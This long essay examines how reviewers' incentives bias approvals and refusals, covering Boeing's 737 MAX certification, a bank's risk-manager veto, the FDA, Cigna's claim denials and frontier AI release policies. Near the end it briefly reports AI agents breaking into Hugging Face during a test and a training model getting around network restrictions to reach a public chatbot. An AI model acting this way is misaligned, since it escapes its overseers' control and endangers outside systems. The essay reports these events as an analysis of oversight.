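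Crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX in October 2018 and March 2019 killed 346 people. In both, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS, a flight-control system that repeatedly pushed the nose down. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Transportation Committee, describes how the FAA had lost much of its real authority. The agency had delegated 28 of 87 certification tasks to Boeing in 2013 and 79 of 91 by November 2016. About 45 FAA employees, 24 of them engineers, oversaw some 1,500 Boeing representatives. The report cites inspector general findings that the FAA first saw a full picture of how MCAS worked in January 2019, nearly two years after certifying the aircraft.

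More than 520 representatives took part in an internal Boeing survey in November 2016. Of those who responded, 39% believed they had experienced undue pressure, and four-fifths of that group had encountered it more than once. They mentioned heavy workloads, the schedule and confusion about being both a Boeing expert and the FAA's representative. Dennis Muilenburg, then Boeing's chief executive, emphasised to the committee that 97% understood the process for reporting pressure, but that figure doesn't show whether they expected reporting to help. The survey recorded perceptions, so it also doesn't show how often pressure led anyone to approve something they would otherwise have refused.

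One authorised representative raised concerns inside Boeing in 2016 but didn't pass them on to the FAA, and no adequate design change followed, according to Business Jet Traveler's account of the House report. Telling the FAA might not have been enough, because the committee also found that FAA managers had overruled their own technical experts "at the behest of Boeing" (Axios, *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX crashes*, 2020). An expert who expects to be overruled has less reason to object to the next problem. The FAA did investigate some complaints, and sent Boeing letters about possible undue pressure in June 2019 and March 2020, Claims Journal (2020) reported.

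Congress then ordered an outside review. The FAA's resulting *Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review Report* (February 2024) draws on more than 250 interviews. The panel found that Boeing's reorganisation had reduced the opportunities for retaliation, but that managers could still retaliate, particularly through pay and the ranking of staff for furlough (temporary layoff). Some engineers rarely dealt with their new supervisors and still reported to their old ones. Company supervisors who influenced unit members' pay also took part in the annual audits of those members' work. When the panel asked for figures showing whether the reforms had helped, Boeing provided none.

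FAA staff also described cases in which their managers made agreements with Boeing that overruled both the agency's oversight team and Boeing's own unit members, without consulting either group. Even an independent and determined reviewer would have been overruled in these cases.

In September 2024, the FAA accepted all 53 of the panel's recommendations. A year later, it proposed fining Boeing $3.1 million for alleged violations between September 2023 and February 2024. One allegation was that a Boeing employee had pressed a unit member to sign off a 737 MAX to meet the delivery schedule, although the member had determined that the aircraft didn't comply. The FAA had already renewed Boeing's authorisation for three years from June 2025. At the end of September 2025, it began letting Boeing issue airworthiness certificates for some new aircraft again, in alternate weeks with the agency's own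 inspectors.

### A bank that gave risk managers the final say

*Playing the Devil's Advocate* (Berg, 2015) offers better evidence of what a veto can achieve. It examined about 75,000 mortgage applications to a large European bank and found that requiring a risk manager's approval cut defaults by more than half.

According to Berg's 2014 working paper on the same study, loan officers met the customers, and the bank rewarded them for the volume of loans they made. Risk managers worked in one city on fixed salaries, never spoke to customers, and took the blame if too many loans went bad. A risk manager made the final decision on any application that looked risky enough, judging by the bank's automatic rating and the size of the loan compared with the property's value.

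For loans of 90% to 100% of the property's value, the bank extended this requirement in May 2009 to customers with ratings of 6 to 8, where a higher number means a worse risk. Officers continued to decide on customers with ratings of 5 or better. The table shows the share of these loans that defaulted within two years.

| Rating | February 2008 to April 2009 | May 2009 to September 2011 | Risk manager's approval after the change |
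|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 9.36% | 4.36% | Not needed |
| 6 | 14.15% | 2.54% | Needed |
| 7 | 17.44% | 3.46% | Needed |
| 8 | 15.97% | 4.84% | Needed |

Defaults fell everywhere as the economy improved. If defaults at rating 6 had fallen in the same proportion as at rating 5, the rate would have been about 6.6%. The actual rate was 2.5%, about 60% lower. Berg's comparison of all the loans affected by the change gives a similar reduction. A comparison of loans just on either side of the cut-off between ratings 5 and 6 gives a reduction of about two-thirds.

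Officers could have spoiled these comparisons by adjusting an application's figures until it no longer needed a risk manager. The bank's system had kept their original entries, so Berg could correct for this. The estimated effect fell only from 3.3 to 2.9 percentage points, though the corrected estimate was less statistically certain.

The risk managers accepted about 80% of the applications they reviewed. Refusals alone could have halved the default rate only if the refused fifth would have defaulted at three times the average rate for all the applications reviewed. That is possible, but the risk managers' presence probably also improved the applications they received. In slides for a May 2014 talk, Berg compares them to the devil's advocate, the official who argued against candidates for sainthood in the Catholic Church. He suggests that the Church rarely rejected a candidate because the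 official's presence was enough to keep the proposals respectable. Similarly, a loan officer has little reason to spend time on an application that a risk manager will refuse.

The study doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the power to refuse and how much from having a second person look. The bank introduced both together, and separating them would require a third group of loans on which risk managers could only advise. But the risk managers had the same documents as the officers, and the effect was no larger where officers were inexperienced, so the risk managers seem to have mainly added a different incentive. Officers rewarded for volume could have ignored advice, so I expect that advice alone would have achieved less. Bob DeYoung, discussing the paper in *Session on "Risk Management"*, called the results large and very robust, but wanted to know more about what explained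 them.

### When a veto isn't enough

Boeing's unit members and the bank's risk managers could both refuse, but refusing was probably much easier for the risk managers, whose employer blamed them for defaults. A unit member who refused might annoy the people who influenced their pay and career. In the model, a veto raises h to 1 but leaves c unchanged, so a reviewer still has no reason to use it if c is as high as a.

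Adding veto-holders can make matters worse if each relies on the others. Suppose again that 5% of items are harmful, reading costs 0.15 and refusing costs nothing. Working alone, the earlier reviewer with a = 4 reads everything and catches every harmful item.

Suppose a second reviewer has the same veto, and each loses 4 if a harmful item gets past both of them. If the second reads a share g of the items, the first gains only 0.05 × 4 × (1 − g) − 0.15 from reading an item, which falls to zero when g is 25%. If neither knows what the other is doing, the stable outcome is for each to read a quarter of the items at random. They then catch 1 − 0.75², or 44%, of the harmful items, whereas one reviewer alone caught them all. With three reviewers the figure is 35%. If they also share the blame, so that each loses less than 4, they will read even less.

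Psychologists have seen people hold back similarly in emergencies. John Darley and Bibb Latané (1968) had students overhear what sounded like another student having a seizure. Of those who thought nobody else could hear, 85% went for help before the seizure ended, compared with 31% of those who thought four others were listening. The students faced the same temptation as reviewers to leave an unpleasant task to someone else, although they weren't reviewing anything and the samples were small.

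Unions representing FAA staff gave a related warning in February 2017, a month before the agency certified the 737 MAX. According to the House Transportation Committee, the unions objected that the FAA's plans assumed Boeing's unit would reach correct findings without a "second set of eyes" from the agency. People requesting approval may also be less careful when they know a reviewer is in place. *Causal impact of risk oversight function on bank risk* raises the possibility that banks take more risk because having a risk committee and a chief risk officer makes them more confident.

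Reviewers can avoid the problem in the example by agreeing who reads what. If one of the two reads everything, the other's signature adds no scrutiny, which is harmless as long as nobody mistakes it for a second check. They can also divide the work by subject, as NASA's engineering, safety and medical authorities do, so that no reviewer can assume another has checked their part.

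## When the pressure runs towards refusal

Nearly all the reviewers discussed so far had private reasons to approve, but others have private reasons to refuse. Making refusal easier for them would do harm. The best-known example is the FDA, which economists have accused for decades of keeping good drugs from patients because refusing is safer for the officials who decide.

### The case that the FDA is too cautious

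The essay *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay* begins by comparing the victims of the FDA's two kinds of mistake. When the FDA approves a harmful drug, at least some of the people it injures can be identified. Reporters interview a sick child's parents, and anyone can trace the injury to the approval. When the FDA holds back a drug that would have saved people, those people die of the disease they already had. Their families and doctors may never learn that the drug existed.

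The essay's next premise is that the main threat to FDA reviewers is publicity, in the form of congressional hearings, hostile news reports and damaged careers, because they are immune from lawsuits over their decisions. Publicity follows harmful approvals far more often than it follows deaths from delay. The essay concludes that officials will demand more evidence than is good for patients. In the model's terms, *a* is large and *b* is close to zero, which pushes the refusal threshold too low.

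The essay adds that false refusals are harder to correct. A bad drug on the market causes injuries and complaints that eventually lead someone to investigate, while a good drug that nobody can take produces no such evidence. This is a little too strong, because patients in another country may get the drug first, and their results may show how it would help Americans.

Edgar and Rothman, in *New Rules for New Drugs*, trace the FDA's caution to the years after 1962, when Congress strengthened the drug laws. The agency saw its job as minimising risk and left the search for cures to others. Congress had acted after the thalidomide disaster, in which a sedative caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, mostly outside the United States. Frances Kelsey, the FDA reviewer who had withheld approval of the drug, received a medal from President Kennedy, a public reward for refusal that few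 reviewers in any field have had.

Henry Miller, a former FDA official quoted in the essay, describes a supervisor who was afraid to approve a drug. In the early 1980s Miller led the team reviewing genetically engineered human insulin. The team was ready to recommend approval after four months, when reviews averaged more than two and a half years. His supervisor agreed that the evidence was compelling but refused to sign. If anything went wrong, he said, "think how bad it will look that we approved the drug so quickly". The FDA still approved the insulin in October 1982, about five months after the application, so the supervisor's worry can't have delayed it much.

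Some false approvals leave victims who are as hard to identify as those of a false refusal, so the premise about victims doesn't hold for every drug. The painkiller Vioxx, which its maker withdrew in 2004, raised the risk of heart attacks. Heart attacks are common anyway, so doctors usually couldn't tell whether the drug had caused a particular patient's.

### Patients who can complain

The premise that patients stay silent about delays fails when they know what they are waiting for. In October 1988, AIDS activists surrounded the FDA's headquarters to demand faster access to experimental drugs. The essay concedes that the agency faced some criticism over AIDS, but treats this as a rare exception and says that officials could always claim they were just doing their job.

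Daniel Carpenter, the political scientist who studied the FDA's deadlines, thinks the agency worries about its reputation on both sides. He told Harvard Magazine that investors, financial analysts and patient groups start to weigh in as a deadline approaches, and that the main penalty for missing one is criticism. In *Groups, the Media, Agency Waiting Costs, and FDA Drug Approval* (2002), he found that the FDA approved drugs faster when the disease had a wealthy patient organisation or received more press coverage.

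*Why Do Bigger Firms Receive Faster Drug Approvals?*, a study of 766 new drugs submitted to the FDA between 1979 and 2000, offers similar evidence. Large firms got quicker approvals partly because the FDA knew them better and partly because it favoured the first drugs to reach the market for a disease. The study attributes this preference for early drugs to pressure from patients. But the first treatment for a disease usually helps patients more than the fifth, so an agency that ignored pressure might also approve it quickly.

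Politicians also criticise refusals. In a statement for a July hearing (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a House member attacked the FDA for reversing its position on a gene therapy for Huntington's disease. The agency had demanded a new trial, which the member said patient advocates and scientists considered unethical. A reviewer who remembers such hearings has less reason to think that refusing is safe.

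### Calculating a standard for each disease

To judge whether the FDA refuses too much, we need to know how much evidence it should demand, not just that it faces pressure in both directions. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) tried to work this out in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, using American data on how much harm different diseases do.

Under the conventional standard, a trial succeeds only if a drug with no benefit would have had at most a 2.5% chance of producing such a favourable result. A stricter standard lets fewer useless drugs through but rejects more useful ones. The researchers looked for the standard that minimises the expected harm from both errors combined. In the working-paper version, they put the best standard at 27.9% for pancreatic cancer, which is usually fatal and which they treat as having no existing therapy. For prostate cancer, which is less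 deadly, they find that 2.5% is too lenient.

*A Deadly Caution* (2015), from the free-market think tank FEE, praised Montazerhodjat and Lo's 2015 working paper under a subheading that called the FDA "far too conservative". The paper's prostate result contradicts that as a general claim. A single standard for every disease will be too strict for some and too loose for others, even if the officials who apply it don't fear blame.

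How strict a standard is in practice also depends on how many of the drugs in trials work. Suppose half of them do, and trials detect nine in ten of the drugs that work. With a 27.9% standard, about 24% of the drugs that pass will be useless. If only one in ten works, that share rises to 74%, and it would be 20% even with the 2.5% standard. An official who expects most candidates to fail could therefore reject the 27.9% standard without being timid.

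The FDA already accepts weaker evidence for many cancer drugs than the 2.5% rule requires, so the gap for pancreatic cancer is probably smaller than calculated. But the agency still puts the conventional standard first. Its January 2026 guidance on trials that use Bayesian statistics (methods that combine new results with earlier evidence) lists controlling the rate of false positives as the first suggested way to define success (*fda guidance on bayesian clinical trials*, 2026).

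### Accountability and the drug not yet on sale

Psychologists have also tested whether accountability makes people more cautious in decisions about drugs. Tetlock and Boettger (1994), in *Accountability amplifies the status quo effect when change creates victims*, asked people to judge whether a drug was acceptable for the American market. They varied the drug's risks and benefits, whether it was already on sale, and whether participants felt accountable for their answers.

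Participants accepted less risk from a drug that wasn't yet on sale, and less when they felt they would have to answer for their decision. If a drug that wasn't yet on sale posed a moderate or high risk, accountable participants were also more likely to delay the decision or pass it to somebody else, even though the drug would save many more people than it would kill.

Accountability also led these participants to reason about the problem in more complex ways, so laziness doesn't explain why they avoided saying yes. In the model, this happens when accountability raises the penalty for approving something harmful but adds little to the penalty for withholding something useful.

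People tolerated more risk from a drug that doctors were already prescribing, because rejecting it would mean changing the status quo. By the same logic, an official may hesitate to withdraw a drug that they would refuse to approve if it were new. The shuttle *Challenger*'s engineers faced a similar problem when "safe to fly" had become the default.

The experiment involved no real patients or careers, so it can't show how large the effect is at the FDA. Tetlock and Boettger hesitate to call the reluctance irrational. Someone who believes causing a death is worse than failing to prevent one may knowingly turn down a drug that would save more people than it killed.

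### Officials who avoid complaints

Fear of complaints can make an official too lenient or too strict, depending on which decisions draw them. Leaver (2007), in *Bureaucratic Minimal Squawk Behavior*, models an official who wants to make good decisions but also wants others to think her competent. The economist George Hilton had coined "minimal squawk" in 1972 to describe regulators who keep companies happy in the hope of a job with them. Leaver's official wants the respect of colleagues or a good position elsewhere, not a job with those companies.

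In the model, the official regulates an electricity company whose costs are equally likely to be low or high. Only the company knows which. The official can be tough, by starting a review to cut the company's prices, or generous, by leaving them alone. The right choice is to be tough if costs are low and generous if they are high. She receives a hint about the costs, which is more reliable if she is more able. The people who judge her can't observe her ability directly. If the company publicises her mistakes when she has been tough but stays quiet when she has been generous, her judges learn about only some of her errors.

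Suppose half of officials are able and get the right hint 90% of the time, while the rest get it 60% of the time. If everyone follows their hints, observers learn nothing from a generous decision, so they still put the chance that the official is able at 50%. A tough decision that proves correct raises this to 60%, and one that proves mistaken lowers it to 20%.

Now suppose the hint indicates low costs. An able official who acts on it by being tough can expect observers to put the chance that she is able at 56% on average, so toughness improves her reputation. A less able official can expect only 44%, so she protects her reputation better by being generous, even though she believes toughness is more likely to be right.

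If her reputation matters enough to her, she will sometimes ignore the hint. With these numbers, being seen as certainly able must matter to her more than about 3.3 times as much as making a correct decision. But she won't be generous every time, because if less able officials were never tough, a tough decision would prove that an official was able, and they would all want to make one. In Leaver's solution, able officials follow their hints and less able ones are tough only some of the time.

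The bias reverses if somebody publicises wrongful approvals instead of wrongful refusals, because less able officials then conceal their mistakes by refusing. If every mistake becomes public, or none does, the bias disappears, because neither approving nor refusing conceals mistakes better. Even fierce criticism therefore need not bias an official, as long as it falls on both kinds of error.

Leaver tested the model on 99 electric utilities in 39 American states between 1982 and 1990. State commissioners with shorter terms need another job sooner, so they should care more about their reputations and start fewer price reviews. If companies were instead bribing commissioners, she argues, longer terms should produce fewer reviews, because a corrupt relationship takes time to build.

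Reviews were more common when terms were longer, especially if a company's operating costs had been falling and a price cut was more likely to be justified. For the companies whose costs had fallen most, the chance of a review was about 12 percentage points higher with a six-year term than with a five-year one. The longer term made no difference for companies whose costs had risen most.

Electricity prices were also lower where commissioners served longer. Leaver estimates that an extra year saved the average household about $20 annually, but she assumes it used about 31,000 kilowatt-hours a year, roughly three times as much as a typical American home. At 10,000 kilowatt-hours, her price difference of 0.067 cents per kilowatt-hour comes to about $7.

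These results count against simple bribery, but they are weaker evidence that commissioners were avoiding complaints. Commissioners with longer terms also have more time to learn how to conduct a review. Leaver replies that reviews fell abruptly after states shortened terms, before commissioners could have lost experience. This supports her explanation, but only 11 states shortened terms in the longer dataset she used for this check. Her records also don't consistently show whether the commission or the company asked for a review.

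### Refusing claims without opening the file

An insurer's doctor can lean towards refusal because it takes less time. ProPublica's *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023) describes how the American health insurer Cigna handled some bills for tests and procedures. A computer program checked each treatment against a list of those Cigna considered appropriate for the patient's diagnosis. If the treatment wasn't listed, a company doctor could sign the refusal without opening the patient's file, and could sign many at once.

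Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. These refusals were as automatic as rubber-stamped approvals, so a claim with a good medical justification in the file would have got the same answer as one without.

The number of refusals doesn't show how many were wrong, just as a 98% approval rate doesn't show how many bad warrants a judge signed. Many of the claims may have fallen outside the patient's policy. Cigna said the system sped up payment for routine tests, and that nobody went without care because of the reviews, since they happened after treatment. But a patient could still be left with the bill if Cigna refused the claim.

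Few patients object to a refusal, though they have good reason to. When Cigna added one test to the system, it expected only about 5% of people to appeal, according to ProPublica. An appeal takes the patient's time and may never reach the doctor who signed the refusal. That doctor could refuse with a click, but approving a flagged claim would have meant opening the file and spending the employer's money.

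A congressional committee and insurance regulators questioned Cigna about the system within weeks of the report, and patients in California filed a class action that July. In March 2025, a federal judge found some of the claims strong enough to proceed but did not decide whether they were true.

A California law that took effect in January 2025 requires a licensed clinician to decide whether care is medically necessary, and bars insurers from leaving refusals to software. Licensed doctors already signed Cigna's refusals, so requiring a doctor's signature wouldn't by itself have changed much. The law's requirement that software consider the patient's medical history is more useful, because somebody then has to include the file's contents in the decision.

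### What the FDA has changed since 2025

The FDA has recently changed the consequences of both refusing and approving. In July 2025 it began publishing large numbers of complete response letters, in which it tells a company why it can't approve a drug in its current form. It had usually kept these letters confidential, which left companies to describe their own rejections. In 2015, FDA researchers compared 61 letters with the companies' press releases and found that the releases gave only 93 of the agency's 687 reasons, according to Life Science Leader's *An Incomplete Response*.

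Publishing the FDA's refusal letters could make refusing easier, because a reviewer attacked by investors and patients could point to the reasons in the letter. It could also make refusing harder, because outsiders can find mistakes in the letters and FDA staff have to remove trade secrets before releasing them. Scott Gottlieb, a former FDA commissioner who decided against publishing the letters, later said the obstacle was the work of redacting them, not the industry's objections.

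The policy has changed too often to show which effect is larger. The FDA stopped releasing new letters in April 2026, after lawyers for an unnamed manufacturer petitioned it, and started again in July. A lawyer quoted in RAPS's *Expert* argued that publishing letters for unapproved drugs breaks the agency's own rules. *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures* (Liu, 2026) reported in November that the releases seemed to have stopped again. Any change in the refusal rate over this period would be hard to attribute to the letters.

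Another programme put pressure on reviewers to approve. From June 2025, the Commissioner's National Priority Vouchers offered decisions on selected drugs within one to two months instead of the usual 10 to 12, according to Psychiatric Times' *What the FDA's Reported Voucher Pause Could Mean for Psilocybin Reviews*. A council of political appointees oversaw the reviews. A reviewer who wanted more time for one of these drugs would have had to disappoint both the company and the agency's leaders, who had already called the drug a national priority.

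By November 2026 the FDA had approved 12 of the 22 drugs with vouchers, including five after Marty Makary, the commissioner who created the programme, left in May. BioSpace's *FDA’s commissioner voucher program reportedly shuttered ahead of Senate vote on Overton* cites a Reuters report that the agency had since shelved the programme and that the council had gone dormant, though the FDA said work was continuing. The two most recent approvals hadn't gone through the council. The 12 approvals don't show that vouchers made reviewers more lenient, because the agency chose the drugs and may have chosen strong ones. A fair test would compare drugs with vouchers to similar drugs on the ordinary timetable and follow both groups for safety problems.

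### Predicting which way a new reviewer will lean

Whether the pressure runs towards approval or refusal depends largely on who can complain effectively, which error people can trace to the reviewer, and which answer takes more work. The table shows how these factors apply to four reviewers.

| Reviewer | Who can make trouble for the reviewer | Error that people can trace | Answer that takes more work | Likely lean |
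|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utah judge reading a warrant application | The police officer | Usually neither | Refusal | Approval |
| FDA official, disease with no organised patients | Injured patients, the press and Congress | False approval | Neither, clearly | Refusal |
| FDA official, disease with organised patients | The same people, plus patients who are waiting | Both | Neither, clearly | Hard to predict |
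| Cigna doctor with a flagged claim | The employer | False refusal, if the patient appeals | Approval | Refusal |

The three can conflict, and the evidence doesn't establish a fixed weight for each. Cigna's patients could show that a refusal was wrong, but this seldom caused trouble for the doctor who had signed it. A complaint puts pressure on a reviewer only if it reaches them or somebody with power over them.

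Anyone setting up a new review body can ask four questions before it makes its first decision:

- Who will learn of a refusal, who will learn of an approval, and which of them can affect the reviewer's job?
- If an approved item does harm, how soon will anyone connect it to the approval, and could anyone ever show that a refused item was harmless?
- What does the reviewer have to write, read or argue about for each answer?
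- What happens if the reviewer does nothing?

Suppose a hospital committee decides whether dying patients may take an untested drug. The families will know about a refusal and can go to the newspapers, but most people will blame the disease if a patient dies after an approval. This committee will probably lean towards approval. A second committee decides whether healthy volunteers may take the same drug. No volunteer suffers from a refusal, but if one collapses after the first dose, people will ask who allowed it. This second committee will probably lean towards refusal, even if the same doctors sit on both.

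## Deciding whether to release a frontier AI model

A company that has trained a frontier model, one of the most capable AI models of its time, has to decide whether to release it. The teams that built the model usually want to, and a few colleagues or executives have to agree, so the requester and the reviewer work for the same company. If they get it wrong, many of those harmed will be outsiders, such as a hospital whose computers somebody breaks into with the model's help.

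There is a simple argument for distrusting such a review:

1. A reviewer at an AI company pays more for refusing a release than for approving it.
2. Reviewers respond to this difference by approving more, or by looking less closely.
3. Nothing outside the company makes up for it.
4. When a company clears its own model, outsiders therefore learn less than they may think.

To judge whether reviewers approve releases too easily, it is more useful to look at the consequences they face for approving or refusing than to count cancelled launches. A company that never cancels a launch may simply build safe models.

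### Who decides at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic and OpenAI each wrote their own rules for deciding whether to release a model. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect in July. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* dates from April 2025. OpenAI (2026) still called the framework the foundation of its approach in May, but by August the company was rewriting it, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

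OpenAI sorts dangerous models into two levels. High-capability models could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical-capability models could open up new ones. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of internal safety leaders, judges whether the safeguards are good enough. At Anthropic, an employee called the Responsible Scaling Officer is in charge of carrying out the Responsible Scaling Policy. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic, appoints some of the company's directors.

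| | Anthropic (July 2026) | OpenAI (April 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Who recommends | In-house experts, who draft a Risk Report for colleagues to criticise | The Safety Advisory Group |
| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The chief executive, or someone the chief executive names |
| Written reasons for a yes | Required, and published with redactions | Required from the group; OpenAI also publishes its reasoning for major releases |
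| Written reasons for a no | Not required | Required from the group, but OpenAI need not publish them |
| Who else can stop it | The board and the trust, if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the risks that rivals already pose | The board, which can reverse a decision |
| Effect of a rival's release | Can end a duty to delay | Can lower the safeguards OpenAI requires, on certain conditions |

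Officially, approving a release takes at least as much writing as refusing one, unlike approving a warrant under Utah's rule. Anthropic must explain why it believes a model's benefits justify its risks if it releases the model, but it doesn't have to explain publicly why it withholds one. Once OpenAI has classed a model as dangerous, the burden of proof also falls on whoever wants to release it, because the company's advisory group is supposed to recommend release only if it is confident in the safeguards. The presumption against release is weaker before then. If the model scores below a preset threshold on automated tests, the group may conclude that the model isn't dangerous and recommend nothing further.

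OpenAI's rules also make refusing harder by requiring the group to try to keep its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still dealing with the risk. That makes sense for a reviewer who knows what is wrong, but one with a serious worry that is still vague can only ask for more tests.

OpenAI's leaders can also decide without the group, which can comment but cannot veto or "filibuster" a decision. The leaders appoint its members for one-year terms and choose its chair. OpenAI says the short terms are meant to bring in fresh perspectives, but they also mean that a member who objects will need the leaders' goodwill within a year to be reappointed. The electricity commissioners in Leaver's study started fewer price reviews when their terms were shorter.

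The group may still have a lot of real authority, since a chief executive has little time to study test results. Outsiders could judge this if they knew how often the leaders ignore the group's advice. Employees can ask for a summary of its recommendation, but OpenAI's rules don't require the company to publish one.

One of the teams behind these reviews may no longer exist. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, in July 2026. OpenAI denies this and says the team remains, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI preparedness team*.

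Google DeepMind and Meta published comparable frameworks in 2025. Google DeepMind's framework allowed general release of a dangerous model only after a corporate governance body found the argument for its safety adequate. The company warned that its adoption of the rules might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. Meta left the decision to a leadership team. It reserved its highest risk level for models that would "uniquely" make a catastrophe possible, so Meta's own model could drop out of that category if a rival had an equally dangerous one.

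### What a refusal costs the company, and the reviewer

The heavier costs of refusing are commercial. OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that stricter security for its research had brought "great cost and delays". It estimated that monitoring its models for dangerous behaviour added roughly 20% to the computing power spent on running them. According to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), in November the company cited the competitive disadvantage of a pause in September as a reason for common industry standards. eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* quotes Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, as saying that slowing down voluntarily "worsens your positioning in the race".

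OpenAI has an interest in making its sacrifices sound large, and outsiders cannot check the figures. But delay almost certainly costs money when rivals release new models every few weeks.

These losses fall on the company, but the explanation given earlier concerns what the reviewer loses by refusing. The chief executive feels the company's losses directly, because investors and staff will blame whoever is in charge for a missed launch. A safety adviser feels them less. Many employees at AI companies own shares, so they lose something from a delay, but an adviser may care more about avoiding an argument with colleagues who have worked on the model for a year. No study has measured either effect.

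A company may also release too readily even when no reviewer is afraid to refuse. Suppose a harmful release would do 99 units of harm to the world but only 9 to the company, because most of the victims are outsiders, while withholding a harmless model would mean a loss of 1 unit for either. Refusing would be best for the world whenever the chance of harm was above 1%, but best for the company only above 10%. A reviewer who loyally served the company would therefore approve a model with a 5% chance of harm, even if refusing carried no personal penalty.

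The people who decide whether to release a model do seem to face worse consequences for refusing than for approving. The same is plausible for their advisers, but the evidence is mostly how the advisers' job is structured.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

A promise made in advance can make refusing easier, since the reviewer can point to a rule that everyone accepted before they knew whom it would inconvenience. Anthropic used to have such a rule, a commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards.

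On 24 February, Anthropic (2026) announced a rewritten policy that no longer makes this promise unconditionally. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. It now promises to delay as needed in two situations, both involving models that can automate AI research or dramatically speed up AI progress. In the first, Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a convincing case that the model is safe. In the first situation, the duty to delay ends if Anthropic stops believing that its lead is significant.

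In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remains free to pause in any other circumstances. But a reviewer is in a weaker position when the company may pause than when it must. Anyone who wants to stop a launch now has to persuade colleagues each time, and those colleagues can reply that a rival will release something similar anyway.

There is a decent case for the change. If a company would have broken its promise under pressure, the promise gave outsiders false comfort. Anthropic must also explain more under the new policy when it decides to release a model. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, points out that Anthropic can now signal that it considers the industry's overall risk unacceptable even when it goes ahead with a release. If Anthropic's argument relies heavily on the risks that rivals already pose, the trust must approve too, and the trust's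 members don't lose money from a delay.

Critics felt misled. One commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the forum LessWrong, recalled Anthropic employees describing the old policy as an explicit commitment that people should hold the company to.

OpenAI's behaviour in August 2026 suggests written commitments can matter. In July, during a test, its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. On 7 August OpenAI said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra, a different unreleased model, had Critical hacking abilities, and it slowed the model's development as its framework required, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). It also paused some training for two weeks, which Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) described as the company's first such pause over safety.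 That month, Anthropic said its most capable models would not need a pause if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

OpenAI's stricter written rule may not explain why it stopped and the other company didn't. OpenAI had just suffered an embarrassing breach, and the two companies were judging different models. The delay was also short, and postponing a release does a company much less harm than refusing it. On 1 September, OpenAI declared in *Path to Astra* that the model did meet the Critical threshold and set out stronger safeguards for its release, which followed within days.

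### Reports of hurried testing

If reviewers have a lot to lose by refusing, they might approve models they believe are unsafe, or they might find out less about the models they review. Most of the public evidence is about the second problem.

The Washington Post, citing anonymous sources, reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had squeezed the safety tests of its model GPT-4o into a single week before launching it that May. One source said the company had planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe to launch. Lindsey Held, an OpenAI spokeswoman, replied that the company had not cut corners, but conceded that the launch had been stressful for its teams. Jan Leike, who had jointly led OpenAI's work on the long-term risks of AI, made a broader public criticism when he resigned that May, writing that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

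In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, again mainly from anonymous sources, that OpenAI had cut the time testers had to examine a new model from months to days. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said on the record that the company had not run some promised tests on its newer models. OpenAI's Johannes Heidecke defended the company's balance between speed and thoroughness. *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025) reports that the company revised its framework the same month and was relying more on automated tests, which it said would let it keep up with faster product development.

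Automated tests make this evidence harder to interpret, because a week may be enough if software now does what used to take people months. The anonymous sources were also describing their impressions, and people who feel rushed are more likely to call a reporter. But several of them independently described the same pressure, and OpenAI disputed how much it mattered more than whether it existed.

A less dramatic example comes from Anthropic, whose early policy required a full round of tests every three months. In October 2024 it extended the interval to six months because the shorter one had forced its teams to prioritize frequent tests over thorough ones. Anthropic also disclosed that some of its tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, though it believed the risk of badly underestimating those abilities was low. A safety rule set this deadline rather than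 a launch date, but it still seems to have reduced the quality of the checking.

None of these reports shows that a company released a model that better testing would have stopped. They support the claim that time pressure makes reviewers look less closely, but offer little evidence about how reviewers then decide.

Several events in 2026 are evidence against the tendency to approve too easily. OpenAI introduced a rule that puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue training. If monitoring software flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, OpenAI expects staff to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. On 20 September a model in training got around its network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. An alarm went off after 15 minutes, but stopping the run took about two and a half hours more, according to Mint's *OpenAI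 pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. It is unclear whether the 30-minute rule covered that alarm. OpenAI then halted training and testing of its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese summary of OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*.

According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), Anthropic delayed the first stage of training of new advanced models by six weeks and said no safety incident had prompted the decision. AI companies can evidently choose to delay their work, at least for a few weeks, even without a safety incident.

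### Why OpenAI could afford to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

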